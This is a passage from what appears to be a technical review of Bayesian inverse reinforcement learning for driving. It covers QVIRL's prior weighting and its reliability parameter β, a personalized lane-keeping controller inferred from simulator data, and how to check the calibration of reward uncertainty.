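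On the gridworlds, training compares the posterior with the prior in every state, so this problem doesn't arise. In a continuous environment, training can compare them only at a sample of states. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert didn't visit, for example by running the learner's current policy. This is easy in a simulator, but a real car can't safely drive towards a pedestrian to collect data.

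Unlike the gridworld version, the continuous version also needs a weight on the prior term. Halving this weight has the same effect as counting every demonstration twice, so it generally makes the posterior too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues say that QVIRL is robust to the choice of weight, but the calibration results come from the version without it.

QVIRL also requires a value for β, the expert's reliability. The main experiments used the value that had generated the demonstrations, which nobody would know for a human driver. In a separate gridworld test with wrong values, slightly underestimating β was generally better than overestimating it. With little data, underestimating it even gave better predictions than using the correct value. Bajgar and colleagues suggest learning β along with the Q-values in future work.

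### Real driving data

*Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, November 2026) infers a posterior over the settings of a driving controller rather than over a reward. Kim, Park and Han recorded two people in a driving simulator and used MCMC to infer where in the lane each person prefers to drive and how far ahead the controller should aim. A Gaussian process describes how this look-ahead depends on speed.

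The method recovered a known controller from artificial data, and the two drivers' settings differed by more than their posterior uncertainty. The final controllers also worked with a physical steering wheel connected to a simulated car. However, Kim and colleagues added a penalty for getting too close to the edge of the lane, so their distribution describes settings that are both plausible and safe. If a driver cuts corners, the penalty shifts the distribution away from that driver's true preference.

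*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution over rewards and tests the method on control tasks and recordings of neural activity. A cautious route planner also needs the correlations between the rewards of different states and actions, which the paper leaves to future work.

Real driving also makes calibration harder to check, because nobody knows a driver's true reward. Researchers can test the predicted actions instead. If a model gives some turns a probability of 80%, drivers should make about 80% of them. This test would expose overconfident action predictions, but it can't fully validate the reward intervals, since very different rewards can predict the same behaviour.
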